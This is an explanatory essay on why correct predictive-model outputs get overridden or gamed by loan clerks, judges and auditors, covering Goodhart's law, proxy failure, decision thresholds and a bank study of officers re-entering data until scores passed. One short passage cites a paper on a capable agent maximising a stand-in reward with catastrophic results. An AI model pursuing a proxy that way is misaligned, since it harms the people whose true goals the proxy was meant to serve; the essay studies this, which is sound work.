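# How conflicting incentives cause correct model outputs to be ignored or gamed

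## Accurate models in systems that fail

A predictive model uses facts about a person or firm to estimate something nobody knows yet, such as whether a borrower will repay, what a patient will cost to treat, or whether a defendant will turn up for trial. Banks, courts, insurers, welfare agencies and technology companies use these estimates to make decisions about large numbers of people. Much of the debate over these systems is about whether the estimates are correct, but even a correct estimate does little good if the people who supply its data or act on it gain from a different answer.

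A hypothetical bank refuses loans to applicants with more than a 15% chance of default. Its model gives one applicant a 30% chance, and the estimate is sound, since about thirty in a hundred such applicants would fail to repay. But the bank pays its clerk a commission on every loan and doesn't take it back if the borrower defaults. The clerk can earn the commission by recording an exception and lending anyway, or by entering a higher income so that the model returns 12% and the loan is approved without further questions. Either way, the bank makes a loan that its rule was meant to prevent.

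Three parties are involved besides the model. The *operator* is the organisation that deploys the model and decides what its output triggers (the bank). The *user* is the person who enters data into the model or acts on its output (the clerk; elsewhere a judge or a caseworker). The *scored person* is the person or firm the model makes a prediction about. These roles can overlap, since some operators act on the model's output themselves.

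An output is *correct* if, given honest inputs, it is accurate about the quantity the model's makers built it to predict. A probability is correct if it is accurate over many similar cases, so one applicant who repays does not refute a 30% estimate of default risk. A correct output does not determine the decision. A lender might agree with the 30% estimate and still reasonably make the loan at a high enough interest rate.

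If the loan book goes bad, the bank will probably suspect first that the model is wrong, sometimes correctly. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) reports a police modeller's example of a wrong model. After a tip-off, officers had looked for human trafficking at car washes. The force then trained a model on its records and got what the modeller called "models that tell us where car washes are", an error that benefited nobody.

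*Ignoring* a correct output means deciding against it or not acting on it, without changing the output. This is called an *override* when the user does it on the record. *Gaming* means changing the inputs, the model or the *cut-off* (the score at which the decision changes) to get a wanted output without changing what the output should measure. For example, a borrower who moves a debt into a cousin's name is gaming the model, but one who pays off the debt is not, because the fact has changed and not only the record. (Computer scientists call the study of how people respond to a rule that scores them *strategic classification*.) Some inputs are easier to game than others. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of self-reported diet, which is easy for researchers to collect and just as easy for respondents to falsify.

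### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The gaming of a score is usually explained by *Goodhart's law*, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was referring to the links between the quantity of money and the rest of the economy. These broke down after central banks set targets for money, and the links for the targeted quantities broke down most. Goodhart says he meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", in an account reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), but it held up fairly well. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper from 1986, cites evidence from a range of developed economies that the targeted measure of money had a different relationship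 with the economy from the measures that were not targeted.

A credit model relies on patterns such as people with higher recorded incomes defaulting less often. This pattern holds while clerks record incomes honestly, but weakens once a commission depends on the figure.

*Campbell's law*, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is closely related to Goodhart's law. As quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), it holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law thus adds to Goodhart's the claim that the process being measured is damaged as well as the measure. For example, when teachers drill pupils for one test, the test becomes a worse measure of learning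 and some of the teaching gets worse.

Both laws describe how a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of a goal, diverges from that goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens. In their set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can only see a metric M, so it accepts every case in which M reaches some threshold c. The bank's cut-off works the same way.

In the *regressional* variant, M equals G plus random noise, so picking cases with a high M also favours cases with lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If goal and noise are independent and both follow normal curves centred on zero, the expected value of G, given M, is M multiplied by var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)). With equal variances, a candidate who measures 2 points above average is, on average, truly only 1 point above it. Manheim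 and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this effect, whereas *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest of the four to beat ("just use Bayes"). These claims conflict less than they seem to, because shrinking the estimate by this factor corrects the forecast but does not identify which candidates the noise put on the wrong side of the threshold.

The *extremal* variant occurs when selection pushes M into a range where its relation to G no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so measured speed stops tracking damage in the most destructive storms.

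*Causal* Goodhart comes from the regulator's own action. For example, a wind-speed model may be accurate when someone uses it to choose a site, but filling the site with windmills then slows the wind.

In the *adversarial* variant, another party with different goals causes the collapse. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to kill.

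Three of the four variants of Goodhart's law can occur with only a regulator involved, but the adversarial variant requires another person with an interest in the score. The line between causal and adversarial Goodhart depends on who relies on the measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who changes grades, the same change is causal Goodhart if the teacher relies on the grades and adversarial Goodhart if someone else does.

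They also divide the adversarial variant according to where the other party's motive comes from. Sometimes the other party already has a motive and exploits a rule that it knows the regulator will apply. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, cites the energy company Enron. In electricity markets that set prices by a known optimisation method, an owner of plants or power lines could time maintenance to move prices in its own favour, and Enron did so legally. In a "cobra effect", by contrast, the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. The invented clerk is an example. The bank pays for the number of loans, its proxy for profitable lending, and this leads the clerk to corrupt a second proxy, the credit score, because it stands in the way of making more loans.

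*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it makes things worse. The paper proves that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal. If very large gaps are not rare enough, hard selection on the measure tends to find them. The theorem concerns statistical distributions and does not model deliberate manipulation. Still, a person who enters their own income on a form can make the gap about as large as the form allows, which is a reason to expect gaming to lean towards the harmful end.

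### Proxy failure and what holds it in check

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) groups Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the cobra effect under the term *proxy failure*, meaning that the link between a proxy and a goal weakens when a regulator uses the proxy to reward or select agents. The paper opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats and later for rat tails, at one cent each. People soon saw rats without tails in the city, and some residents had started breeding rats. When the programme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

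John and colleagues argue that pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some actions raise the proxy without serving the goal. Killing a rat raises the proxy and serves the goal, while cutting off its tail and releasing it only raises the proxy and is less work. They observe that such actions often seem to be easier for the agent than honest ones. They expect the problem to grow with the complexity of the system, but say this hypothesis has not yet been rigorously tested. Their conditions don't include bad intent, and they apply the same analysis to peacocks' tails and addiction, where no agent is trying to cheat.

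The failure is usually partial. John and colleagues chose the term by analogy with "market failure", which means a divergence rather than a collapse, and they list several limits on it. Some proxies have such a direct causal link to the goal that nobody can fake them. In other systems, everyone's numbers rise together and the regulator raises the bar to match, so the ranking stays informative despite the inflation. A regulator may also be able to tolerate a noisier measure. The most important limit for organisations is pressure on the regulator itself. For example, a bank that keeps lending to people who default will lose money and eventually investigate why. Where regulators face few such constraints, as in some human institutions, John and colleagues expect the failure to be persistent and far-reaching.

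*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) uses a small calculation to show that maximizing a proxy can lower or raise true value, depending on the circumstances. Suppose that true value is x + y, that resources limit the choice to points where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, and that neither quantity can fall below zero. The proxy counts only x. Maximizing x drives y to zero and gives a total of about 4.25. Someone who began at x = 3, y = 3 loses, because their total was 6, while someone who began at x = 2, y = 2 gains slightly, because theirs was 4. The proxy and the pressure to maximize it are the same in both cases. The result depends on the starting point and on how far y can fall.

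Pernu (2024) also questions the word "failure" in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, replying to John and colleagues that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how wide a view of the system one takes. A falsified score works very well for the clerk. This difficulty seems manageable when the system has an operator, because success can be judged against the operator's stated goal for deploying the model. If the operator's real goal is different, that is worth finding out.

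### Ignoring an output is a different failure

None of this theory covers the clerk who leaves the income field unchanged and records an exception. Goodhart's law concerns the relationship between a measure and a goal, and here that relationship is intact. The predicted default risk is still 30%, and about 30% of such borrowers still default. But the decision no longer follows the model's output, because of who has authority and how they use it.

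If the bank's clerks have overridden the model, the exceptional loans default at the rate the model predicted, so comparing the two rates shows that the model was right. If clerks have falsified incomes, loans recorded with a 12% risk of default will default at 30%, which is hard to distinguish from a model error in the bank's records. The bank might well blame the model and retrain it on the falsified data. The new model would then give less weight to stated income, even for applicants whose clerks reported it truthfully. The bank could distinguish gaming from model error only by checking the inputs against an independent source, such as payslips.

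The same conflict of interest can lead the clerk to override the model or to falsify its inputs. The clerk's *private cost* of a bad loan (the loss to the person who decides, as distinct from the loss to everyone affected) is zero, but the clerk still earns a commission. The clerk's choice between the two depends on the drawbacks of each, such as the trouble of justifying an exception or the risk that someone asks for the payslip. If the bank forbids exceptions but leaves the commission unchanged, falsification becomes more attractive.

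### Why users override a model

Not every override is self-serving. In late 2016, Veale and colleagues asked 27 people who build and run such systems what happens to the outputs. Most were public servants and contractors, and all worked in five OECD countries that did not include the United States. Their systems covered tax, policing, justice and child protection.

Veale and colleagues remark that gaming by people inside the organisation has received much less attention than gaming by the people being scored. The analytics lead at one tax agency did not want to give the agency's own auditors the model's variables and weights, for fear that they would investigate according to their idea of how the model worked and disregard its actual output. The auditors were therefore told what the model was looking for, and in what population, but got no individual risk profiles. A second worry concerned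 auditors who use the model and whose findings become training data for its next version. If their earnings depend on what they find, an auditor who spots a small fraud might wait for it to grow. Both are officials' worries about what auditors might do, not cases that anyone had caught.

The interviews contain more detail about overrides, and most of the reasons have little to do with money. A modeller in a justice ministry said that staff might use an output only when it "aligns with the intuition of the user". A tax official found that people lose faith in a model that lacks their favourite risk indicators, without checking how well it performs. The former head of a national predictive policing programme said that helicopter pilots disliked directions because they were used to choosing their own course, while motorcycle police who got a sequence of high-risk areas followed it gladly.

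Other overrides came from information the model lacked. In one national policing project, local intelligence officers reviewed the areas that the model had marked as high-risk. An officer might know that a building was no longer an easy target for burglars because the local government had just changed all the locks. Overriding the model in such a case improves the decision. Workload rarely came up in the interviews, but it could also cause staff to ignore outputs. A caseworker with forty alerts and time for ten will leave thirty alone, regardless of how anyone is paid.

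The evidence is limited because Veale and colleagues found interviewees through available contacts, took notes instead of recording, and talked mainly to modellers and managers. The pilots and auditors had no chance to give their own reasons.

Outcomes can help to separate the causes. If users have information that the model lacks, the cases they override should turn out better than the model predicted. Overrides from distrust need not favour either direction, and if workload is the cause, inaction should rise and fall with the number of cases. Incentives produce a more one-sided pattern. A loan clerk on commission turns refusals into approvals but rarely the reverse, and the loans default at the predicted rate. These overrides should become rarer if the bank pays commission only on loans that perform. In practice the causes mix, and written records are poor evidence of them because the person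 who overrides the model usually also records the reason, so a clerk who wants the commission can write that the applicant seemed reliable.

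## When it pays to ignore or falsify a correct prediction

A judge can believe a risk estimate completely and still do better, personally, by deciding against it. Some simple arithmetic shows when. Let p be the predicted probability of a bad outcome, such as a released defendant committing a new crime. Let C1 be the cost of acting on the prediction needlessly (detaining someone who would have behaved) and C2 the cost of failing to act when action was needed. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p) × C1. Not acting costs p × C2 on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when p × C2 ≥ (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to

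p ≥ C1 / (C1 + C2).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that the decision-maker wants to minimize the average cost.

If a failed release is 3 times as bad for society as a needless detention, a judge acting for society should release every defendant whose predicted risk is below 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. But a failed release may be 9 times as bad for the judge as a needless detention, because a crime by a released defendant can end up in the newspapers, while nobody ever learns that a detained defendant would have behaved. The judge's own threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10.

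This judge goes against correct predictions by detaining defendants whose risk is between 0.10 and 0.25. If a hundred defendants each have a risk of 0.15, detaining them all means 85 needless detentions, a loss of 85. Releasing them all means 15 failures, a loss of 45 for society but 135 for the judge. A more accurate model doesn't change the judge's threshold, so it helps only if it moves defendants out of the 0.10 to 0.25 range.

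A recommendation can change the judge's threshold even if it contains no new information. If the judge can defend a failed release by pointing to the tool's recommendation, the judge's penalty for that failure might fall from 9 to 4. The threshold then rises to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20, and the judge releases defendants whose risk is between 0.10 and 0.20.

The loan clerk's calculation is a little different, because refusing a loan costs the clerk the commission even when the refusal is right. If the commission is 100 and a default costs the clerk L, the clerk prefers to refuse only when the risk of default, p, is high enough that p × L is at least 100. If a default costs the clerk nothing, the clerk never prefers to refuse. If the bank takes back the commission after a default, L is 100, and the clerk still expects to earn 70 from an applicant with a 30% risk. For the clerk's cut-off to match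 the bank's 15%, a default would have to cost the clerk about 667.

### Building the costs into the model

An operator could try to settle the question earlier, by penalising more harmful errors more heavily during training, as engineers often do. Missing pneumonia on a chest X-ray is much worse than a false alarm, so they might penalise a missed case 99 times as heavily.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested whether this works. They trained the same type of model with and without the 99-to-1 weights, then adjusted the unweighted model's predictions to reflect the weights. They scored both on weighted loss, which weighted training is supposed to minimise, and weighted training did worse. For pneumonia, the average loss over five runs was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with the later adjustment, about 7% lower. For pictures of cats in a standard image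 set, it was 0.033 with weighted training and 0.024 with the adjustment. The gains in the final classifications were smaller. The pneumonia score rose from 0.292 to 0.309, but the scores for two other chest conditions did not change.

Their explanation is that the penalty affects both how the model turns a probability into an output and how much it gains by learning that probability. Suppose there are two classes and the true probability of pneumonia is q. With pneumonia cases weighted 99 to 1, the best output is 99q / (99q + 1 − q), which is 0.92 for a patient at 10% and 0.99 for a patient at 50%. The patients' risks are very different, but telling them apart hardly changes the output, so training offers little reward for learning the difference.

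The theory assumes that the model learns imperfectly and that the true probability minimises the unweighted penalty, as it does with standard penalties. The weights would not harm a model that learned everything. The experiments cover two image tasks, and Autor and colleagues allow that weighted training might be best where the early learning is very easy. Weighted training also beat unadjusted predictions from unweighted training, so the costs do have to be taken into account at some stage.

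For bail, these results favour estimating the risk first and choosing the threshold afterwards, which also keeps visible how the judge weighs errors. If a court's contractor trained a model on the judge's private ratio of 9 to 1, a defendant with a true risk of 0.15 would get a score of about 0.61, and anyone reading the score as a probability would not know that the judge's fear of bad publicity had raised it.

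### Recommendations that are costly to defy

In the bail example, a recommendation protected the judge from blame, but it can also expose a judge to blame for departing from it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a designer who chooses when a tool recommends release or detention, and a judge who sees the recommendation before deciding. The tool and the judge each have information that the other lacks, because the tool draws on a large database and the judge hears the defendant answer questions in court.

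Designer and judge agree on C1 and C2 in this model. The judge also pays an extra cost after departing from the recommendation and turning out to be wrong. Call it D2 when the judge released someone against a recommendation to detain, and D1 when the judge detained someone against a recommendation to release. The judge detains above these thresholds:

- after a recommendation to detain, C1 / (C1 + C2 + D2)
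- after a recommendation to release, (C1 + D1) / (C1 + C2 + D1)

The judge compares these thresholds with a risk estimate that already accounts for the recommendation. With losses of 1 and 3, a D2 of 6 lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.10, so a judge who started with society's losses becomes as cautious as the one who feared press coverage. A D1 of 1 raises the threshold after a release recommendation to 0.40.

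The extra loss may come from audits or lawsuits, or it may be psychological. If people treat the recommended option as their reference point and feel losses relative to it twice as strongly as equal gains, D1 equals C1 and D2 equals C2. McLaughlin and Spiess expect D2 to be larger than D1 in many institutions, for much the same reason that a judge suffers more from failed releases than from needless detentions.

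The higher these extra costs are, the more often the judge follows the recommendation and the less they use what only they know. This makes decisions worse from the designer's point of view, by an amount that depends on the setting. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the tool each receive a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the defendant fails exactly when the two numbers add up to 1 or more. With costs of 1 and 3, a judge working alone has an average cost of 0.375 per case. A tool that recommends detention whenever its own number is above one half lowers this to 0.188. Adding a D2 of 6 raises it only to 0.199, which is still much better than having no tool. But a judge so afraid of blame that they follow every recommendation averages 0.5, which is worse than having no tool. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some settings every possible recommendation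 policy does worse than giving no recommendation.

The designer can respond by having the tool give the more intimidating recommendation less often. If judges rarely dare to release against advice to detain, the tool should recommend release in some cases where it would otherwise have recommended detention. The proof assumes that the two parties' private information is unrelated once the shared facts of the case are known. It also assumes that a single number can summarise each party's information, with a higher number always meaning a higher risk. The proof covers small values of D1 and D2. With large values, the effect can reverse in unusual cases.

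Another solution is to let the tool return "don't know". In the two-number example without extra losses, splitting the tool's range into three equal parts lowers the average loss from 0.188 to 0.125, because three answers carry more information than two. When there are extra losses, "don't know" also lets the judge decide the middle cases without contradicting the tool. As long as "don't know" adds no loss of its own, some version of this policy does at least as well as either the judge or the tool alone.

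When the tool shows a risk score instead of a recommendation, the designer can hide scores close to the threshold. This discards information, but in McLaughlin and Spiess's example, hiding a narrow enough band of scores still improves decisions. The example assumes that the judge treats a hidden score as an even chance. A judge who took it as a warning would benefit less.

All this advice is for a judge who, apart from any pressure to follow recommendations, weighs errors as society does. For other judges, McLaughlin and Spiess note, that pressure may improve decisions. The judge in the earlier example considers a failed release as bad as 9 needless detentions. Suppose the court requires written reasons for every detention against a release recommendation, whether or not the detention turns out to be a mistake. If writing them is as unwelcome to the judge as 1.5 needless detentions, the threshold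 becomes (1 + 1.5) / (1 + 9) = 0.25, which is society's. The drawback is that judges with a good reason to detain must also write the reasons, and some may release the defendant to avoid doing so. Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which McLaughlin and Spiess cite, finds that real recommendations do change how judges weigh risks.

### When falsifying pays

A clerk who would rather not defy the model openly can change what goes into it. Falsifying an input pays if

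gain > effort + (chance of being caught × penalty).

If a clerk earns a commission of 100 and faces a 5% chance of being caught and a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty is 50, so the clerk gains by falsifying whenever the effort costs them less than 50. This assumes that the clerk is indifferent to risk and keeps the commission if caught. If the bank takes it back, the expected commission falls to 95 and the limit on effort falls to 45. The clerk's decision depends on their own estimate of the chance of being caught, so checks they don't know about don't deter them.

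Doubling either the chance of being caught or the penalty brings the expected penalty to 100, and then no falsification pays. Banks may find both difficult, because more checking costs money and an employer has few ways to punish a clerk beyond dismissal. The chance of discovery also stays low because the borrower usually wants the loan and has no reason to report the clerk.

The inequality also applies to the clerk's choice between overriding and falsifying. Suppose the clerk counts the trouble of justifying an exception as a loss of 30, and falsifying an income as a loss of 60, made up of 10 for the effort and 50 for the expected penalty. The clerk overrides because the loss is smaller. If the bank then bans exceptions, the clerk falsifies, because the commission of 100 is still more than the loss of 60.

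### Scores just past the cut-off

Falsifying a score brings a gain only if the score reaches the cut-off, while the effort usually grows with the size of the lie. Suppose the bank approves applicants with 600 points or more, and each false point takes the clerk 2 units of effort. If the clerk's limit is 50 units, raising a score to the cut-off is worthwhile only when it takes less than 25 points. The clerk would gain from helping an applicant at 590, who needs 10 points, but not one at 500, who needs 100. An applicant at 650 needs no help. The clerk also has no reason to raise a score beyond 600, since extra points take more effort for the same commission.

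If clerks do this regularly, scores thin out between 576 and 599 and pile up at 600, which economists call *bunching*. Clerks need to know roughly where the cut-off is, but keeping it secret may not prevent bunching for long if they can enter the same applicant several times with different figures, as some loan officers have done. If the interest rate instead fell smoothly with each extra point, small lies might be worthwhile at any score, and the scores would not bunch.

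Bunching at 600 can occur without gaming, because borrowers who know the cut-off may pay off just enough debt to reach it. Borrowers who did so should later default about as often as other people with 600 points, while those whose figures a clerk changed should default as often as people with their true, lower scores.

The gamed cases then change the default rate that a passing score implies. Suppose 1,000 applicants pass honestly and 8% of them, or 80 people, default. Clerks falsify entries so that another 250 pass, and 14% of those, or 35 people, default. The bank now sees 115 defaults among 1,250 borrowers, a rate of 9.2%, which is 1.2 percentage points higher than the rate among applicants who passed honestly.

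That difference looks minor, partly because the group is large. The false entries sit just above the cut-off, so the difference is larger in a narrow range there. Suppose the lowest passing range contains 300 of the honest borrowers and all 250 borrowers with false entries. If the honest ones again default at 8%, the default rate in that range is 59 out of 550, or 10.7%. An operator looking for gaming should therefore compare predicted and actual defaults close to the cut-off, because an average over all approved loans would hide much of the difference.

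A rise of 1.2 points can still turn a profit into a loss. A bank that breaks even at a default rate of 9% would make money on the honest borrowers alone but loses money on the mixed group. If it raises the cut-off, it turns away honest applicants, and the clerks start altering files to meet the new cut-off.

### What the theorems on Goodhart's law add

In the loan example, the score becomes less informative but is still worth using. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's mathematical work on Goodhart's law covers worse cases. They distinguish a weak form of the law from a strong one by keeping only the cases with the highest measured values and looking at the correlation between measure and goal among them. The correlation falls to about zero in the weak form and becomes negative in the strong form, which means that the selected cases that score highest on the measure tend to do worse on the goal than the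 other selected cases.

When the goal and the gap between measure and goal both follow normal curves, the correlation between measure and goal fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. For cases where very large gaps are more common than a normal curve implies, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how strict selection can safely be. If the overall correlation is 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top 49% can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A bank that approves most applicants is therefore much safer relying on a score than an agency that uses one to select a tiny fraction of a population.

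They also ran a small simulation in which a company chooses among 100,000 versions of a content recommender, using a test that underestimates how addictive the content is. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version with the best test result scored 61,099 on the test but only 986 on the goal, while the best available version would have scored 56,539 on the goal. This is a toy example, and they do not present it as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that the version with the highest test score can be far from the best even when the test correlates well with the goal overall.

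Most of these theorems assume that the gap is independent of the goal. Gaming breaks that assumption, because the clerk raises an applicant's score only when the true score is too low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop the assumption in one worst-case theorem. There, stricter selection can make the expected goal fall without limit, even though the gap averages zero at every level of the goal.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also drops the assumption and works out two particular cases. It redefines "weak" to mean that selection leaves the expected goal short of its maximum, and "strong" to mean that selection drives it towards its minimum. It also adds a "benign" form, in which the correlation disappears among the top cases but the goal keeps rising.

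The benign form appears when goal and gap follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the gap. If the goal has a variance of 2, the gap has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, raising a high cut-off by 3 points raises the expected goal by about 2. A negative correlation, where low-quality cases get the larger upward errors, makes this gain slightly larger. In a normal distribution, such a correlation also means that errors lower the scores of the best cases, so a case that still reaches a high score has to be very good. Clerks don't lower the scores of good applicants, so this result does not apply to them.

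In the other case, which is closer to gaming, very large gaps are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal is low. The strong form appears here, and the expected goal shrinks towards zero as the cut-off rises. It shrinks faster when extreme gaps are rarer, so rarer extreme gaps are not always safer. Doubling a high cut-off might cut the expected goal to a quarter or an eighth, depending on how quickly the probability of large gaps falls off. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive this for one specific distribution, and they say that their settings contain no adversarial players.

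The harm also depends on how freely someone can manipulate the measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent that maximises a stand-in for the true reward. If the agent is capable enough, the result is catastrophic unless the stand-in carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, and the agent would do better with a policy that ignored the stand-in. But for any amount of information, however small, some stand-in improves on the status quo, provided that the agent's capabilities are limited enough and that the choice among uninformed policies makes some difference to the true reward. This setting is far from a bank branch, but limiting what a clerk can edit is a practical way to limit how far the clerk can manipulate a score.

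### Whether to remove human discretion

Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, argues against letting a fixed rule decide every case, which is an obvious remedy if users override the model for private reasons. In his theoretical model, an operator needs information that only another party has, such as an applicant who knows their own risk. The applicant can send any message without penalty and wants the same outcome, such as a low insurance premium, whatever the truth is. The operator commits to a rule but can choose how often it binds. In the remaining cases, a human reads the message and decides as the operator would want. Iakovlev interprets the share of cases under the rule as the degree of automation.

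Under full automation, if one message gets better treatment than the others, every applicant sends it. If all messages get equally good treatment, applicants have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, and may answer at random. In the best case, applicants answer honestly and full automation gives the operator the highest payoff of all. But the operator is guaranteed no more than it would get with no information.

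An occasional human decision changes this, as Iakovlev shows with an odd example. Applicants are either high or low, and all of them want to be treated as high. Half the time the rule applies, and applicants who say "high" get the best treatment while those who say "low" get the worst. The other half of the time, a human interprets the message and decides. Applicants will keep using both messages only if the two are equally attractive, so the human has to give the best treatment to those who say "low" and the worst to those who say "high". A sensible human will do that only if the high types are the ones saying "low". Each type therefore claims to be the other, which lets the human tell them apart perfectly.

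Iakovlev finds that full automation never gives the best guaranteed payoff, although the automated share can come as close to 100% as the operator likes. The operator should also ask only a yes-or-no question, since more possible answers give the applicant more ways to be unhelpful. In a numerical example with an insurer and three types of customer, the payoff is about 0.21 with no information, 0.23 guaranteed under the best partly automated scheme, and 0.27 under full automation if everyone answers honestly. With only two types, the guaranteed payoff equals the best one.

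Several assumptions limit what this means for real systems. Iakovlev assumes that people will not all send the same message, although none of his schemes can prevent that outcome. He also assumes that there are no payslips to check and no penalties for lying, but an operator that can verify incomes has a more direct way to get honest answers. Finally, he assumes that the human reviewer wants what the operator wants. That isn't true of a judge who counts a failed release as a loss of 9 or a clerk on commission, so letting either of them decide occasional cases may not provide the guarantee.

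## Loan officers who re-entered data until the score passed

Loan officers at a large European bank were in a position much like the invented clerk's, and they could not override the bank's credit model. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied all 242,011 consumer loan applications at the bank between May 2008 and June 2010, which came from more than 1,000 branches.

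The bank rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using only *hard information*, meaning facts that someone can write down and check, such as income or existing debts, so a loan officer's impression did not count. The rating combined five scores. Four came from the applicant's credit-bureau record, personal details such as age, past use of an account at the bank, and earlier loans there. The fifth, the financial score, came from the income, living costs, assets and debts that the loan officer typed in. The predicted probability of default was 1 / (1 + exp(α + S)), where S is the sum of the five scores and α is a constant, so a point on the financial score counted as much as a point on any other.

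The computer rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cut-off. Loan officers could not overrule it, but they could change the entries and ask for a new rating as often as they liked. One application went through 69 attempts. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. A single risk-management system kept every attempt, but loan officers generally didn't know this, and the bank's risk managers had rarely used it.

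Loan officers earned a fixed salary plus a bonus of up to 25% of that salary. The bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, not on whether borrowers repaid. Another department took over each loan once the customer had it. A better rating raised the officer's fee slightly, but the average fee for a successful application was about 20 times the gain from improving a rating by one notch, so nearly all of the reward came from reaching the cut-off. Managers also ranked the officers at least once a week. The bank checked the archived documents for a random sample of loans, so falsifying data carried some risk, but nobody checked each application before the bank granted the loan.

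### Five attempts in thirteen minutes

On 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11, a loan officer entered a €4,000 application for a customer with a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000. The system rated the application 12 and rejected it. Eleven minutes later the officer raised the income to €1,950, but the rating stayed at 12.

About half a minute later, the officer lowered the entered debts to €10,000, and the rating improved to 11, a pass. The officer manually rejected this version and entered debts of €19,000 instead, which returned the rating to 12. Within another minute, the officer had changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

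The officer may have been looking for the highest debt that would still pass, or may have started to correct the figure and then given up. Either way, Berg and colleagues point out that re-entering €10,000 clearly did not correct an earlier mistake, because the officer had already replaced that figure and returned to it only when €19,000 failed. The bank's official records contained only the fifth attempt, which looked like an ordinary application with debts of €10,000 and a rating of 11.

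### What happened when the cut-off moved

The evidence that re-entering data was a pattern rather than an exception comes from January 2009, when the bank's management, worried about the economy after the financial crisis, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11. Management did not change the rating method, the bonus or the sales targets, so officers had to meet the same targets with fewer eligible customers.

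An applicant rated 12 would have passed in December 2008 but failed in January 2009. If officers were re-entering data for reasons unrelated to the cut-off, the number of attempts for such applicants should have stayed about the same.

| Rating at first attempt | Average attempts, cut-off at 14 | Average attempts, cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
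| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

Before the change, the average number of attempts jumped from 2.09 at a rating of 14 to 3.23 at 15. Afterwards the jump was between 11 and 12, from 1.93 to 2.76. Applicants rated 15 or worse got fewer attempts than before, presumably because they were now too far from the cut-off to be worth the trouble. A general change in officers' habits during the recession wouldn't easily explain why attempts rose at 12, stayed the same at 10 and fell at 15. After controlling for the customer, the loan and the individual officer, Berg and colleagues find roughly 30% more attempts when the first one failed.

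Of the roughly 35,400 applications that failed at the first attempt, only about 16%, or 5,600, had passed by the last. The improvement came almost entirely from the financial score, the one score officers could edit. It rose by 0.188 on average after a failed first attempt, compared with 0.029 after a pass, while the other four scores barely moved in either group. By the bank's formula, a rise of 0.188 lowers the predicted odds of default by about 17%.

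### Honest corrections or false entries

Loan officers might change data after a rejection because they rechecked the form and found mistakes. If they were only correcting errors, the borrowers whose data they changed should default about as often as others with the same final rating.

Borrowers defaulted more often when their loan officer had made more than two attempts at entering their data. With the cut-off at 11, 7.83% of borrowers with a final rating of 11 defaulted within twelve months if the officer had made one or two attempts, compared with 10.11% if the officer had made more. With the cut-off at 14, the corresponding default rates for borrowers with a final rating of 14 were 7.09% and 12.15%.

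The difference in default rates is statistically clear only at the cut-off. If it arose because customers with complicated finances needed more attempts and also defaulted more, however honest the officer, it should appear at every rating. At a rating of 11, while the cut-off was still 14, the two default rates were 4.75% and 5.83%, a gap that could well be chance. The comparison probably understates the effect of false entries, because an officer who changed one figure and passed at the second attempt falls into the group with one or two attempts.

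Berg and colleagues also looked at which figures officers changed. Among loans with the same final rating, a 10% cut in recorded living costs was associated with a default rate about 0.24 percentage points higher, when the average default rate was 2.49%. If the new figures were true, the final rating would already reflect them, and the history of changes would not help to predict default. Cuts in recorded debts also predicted default, but increases in income and assets did not. An officer needs documents to add income or assets, but can lower debts and costs by leaving some out. Attempts in quick succession were also associated with more defaults, although this effect is small.

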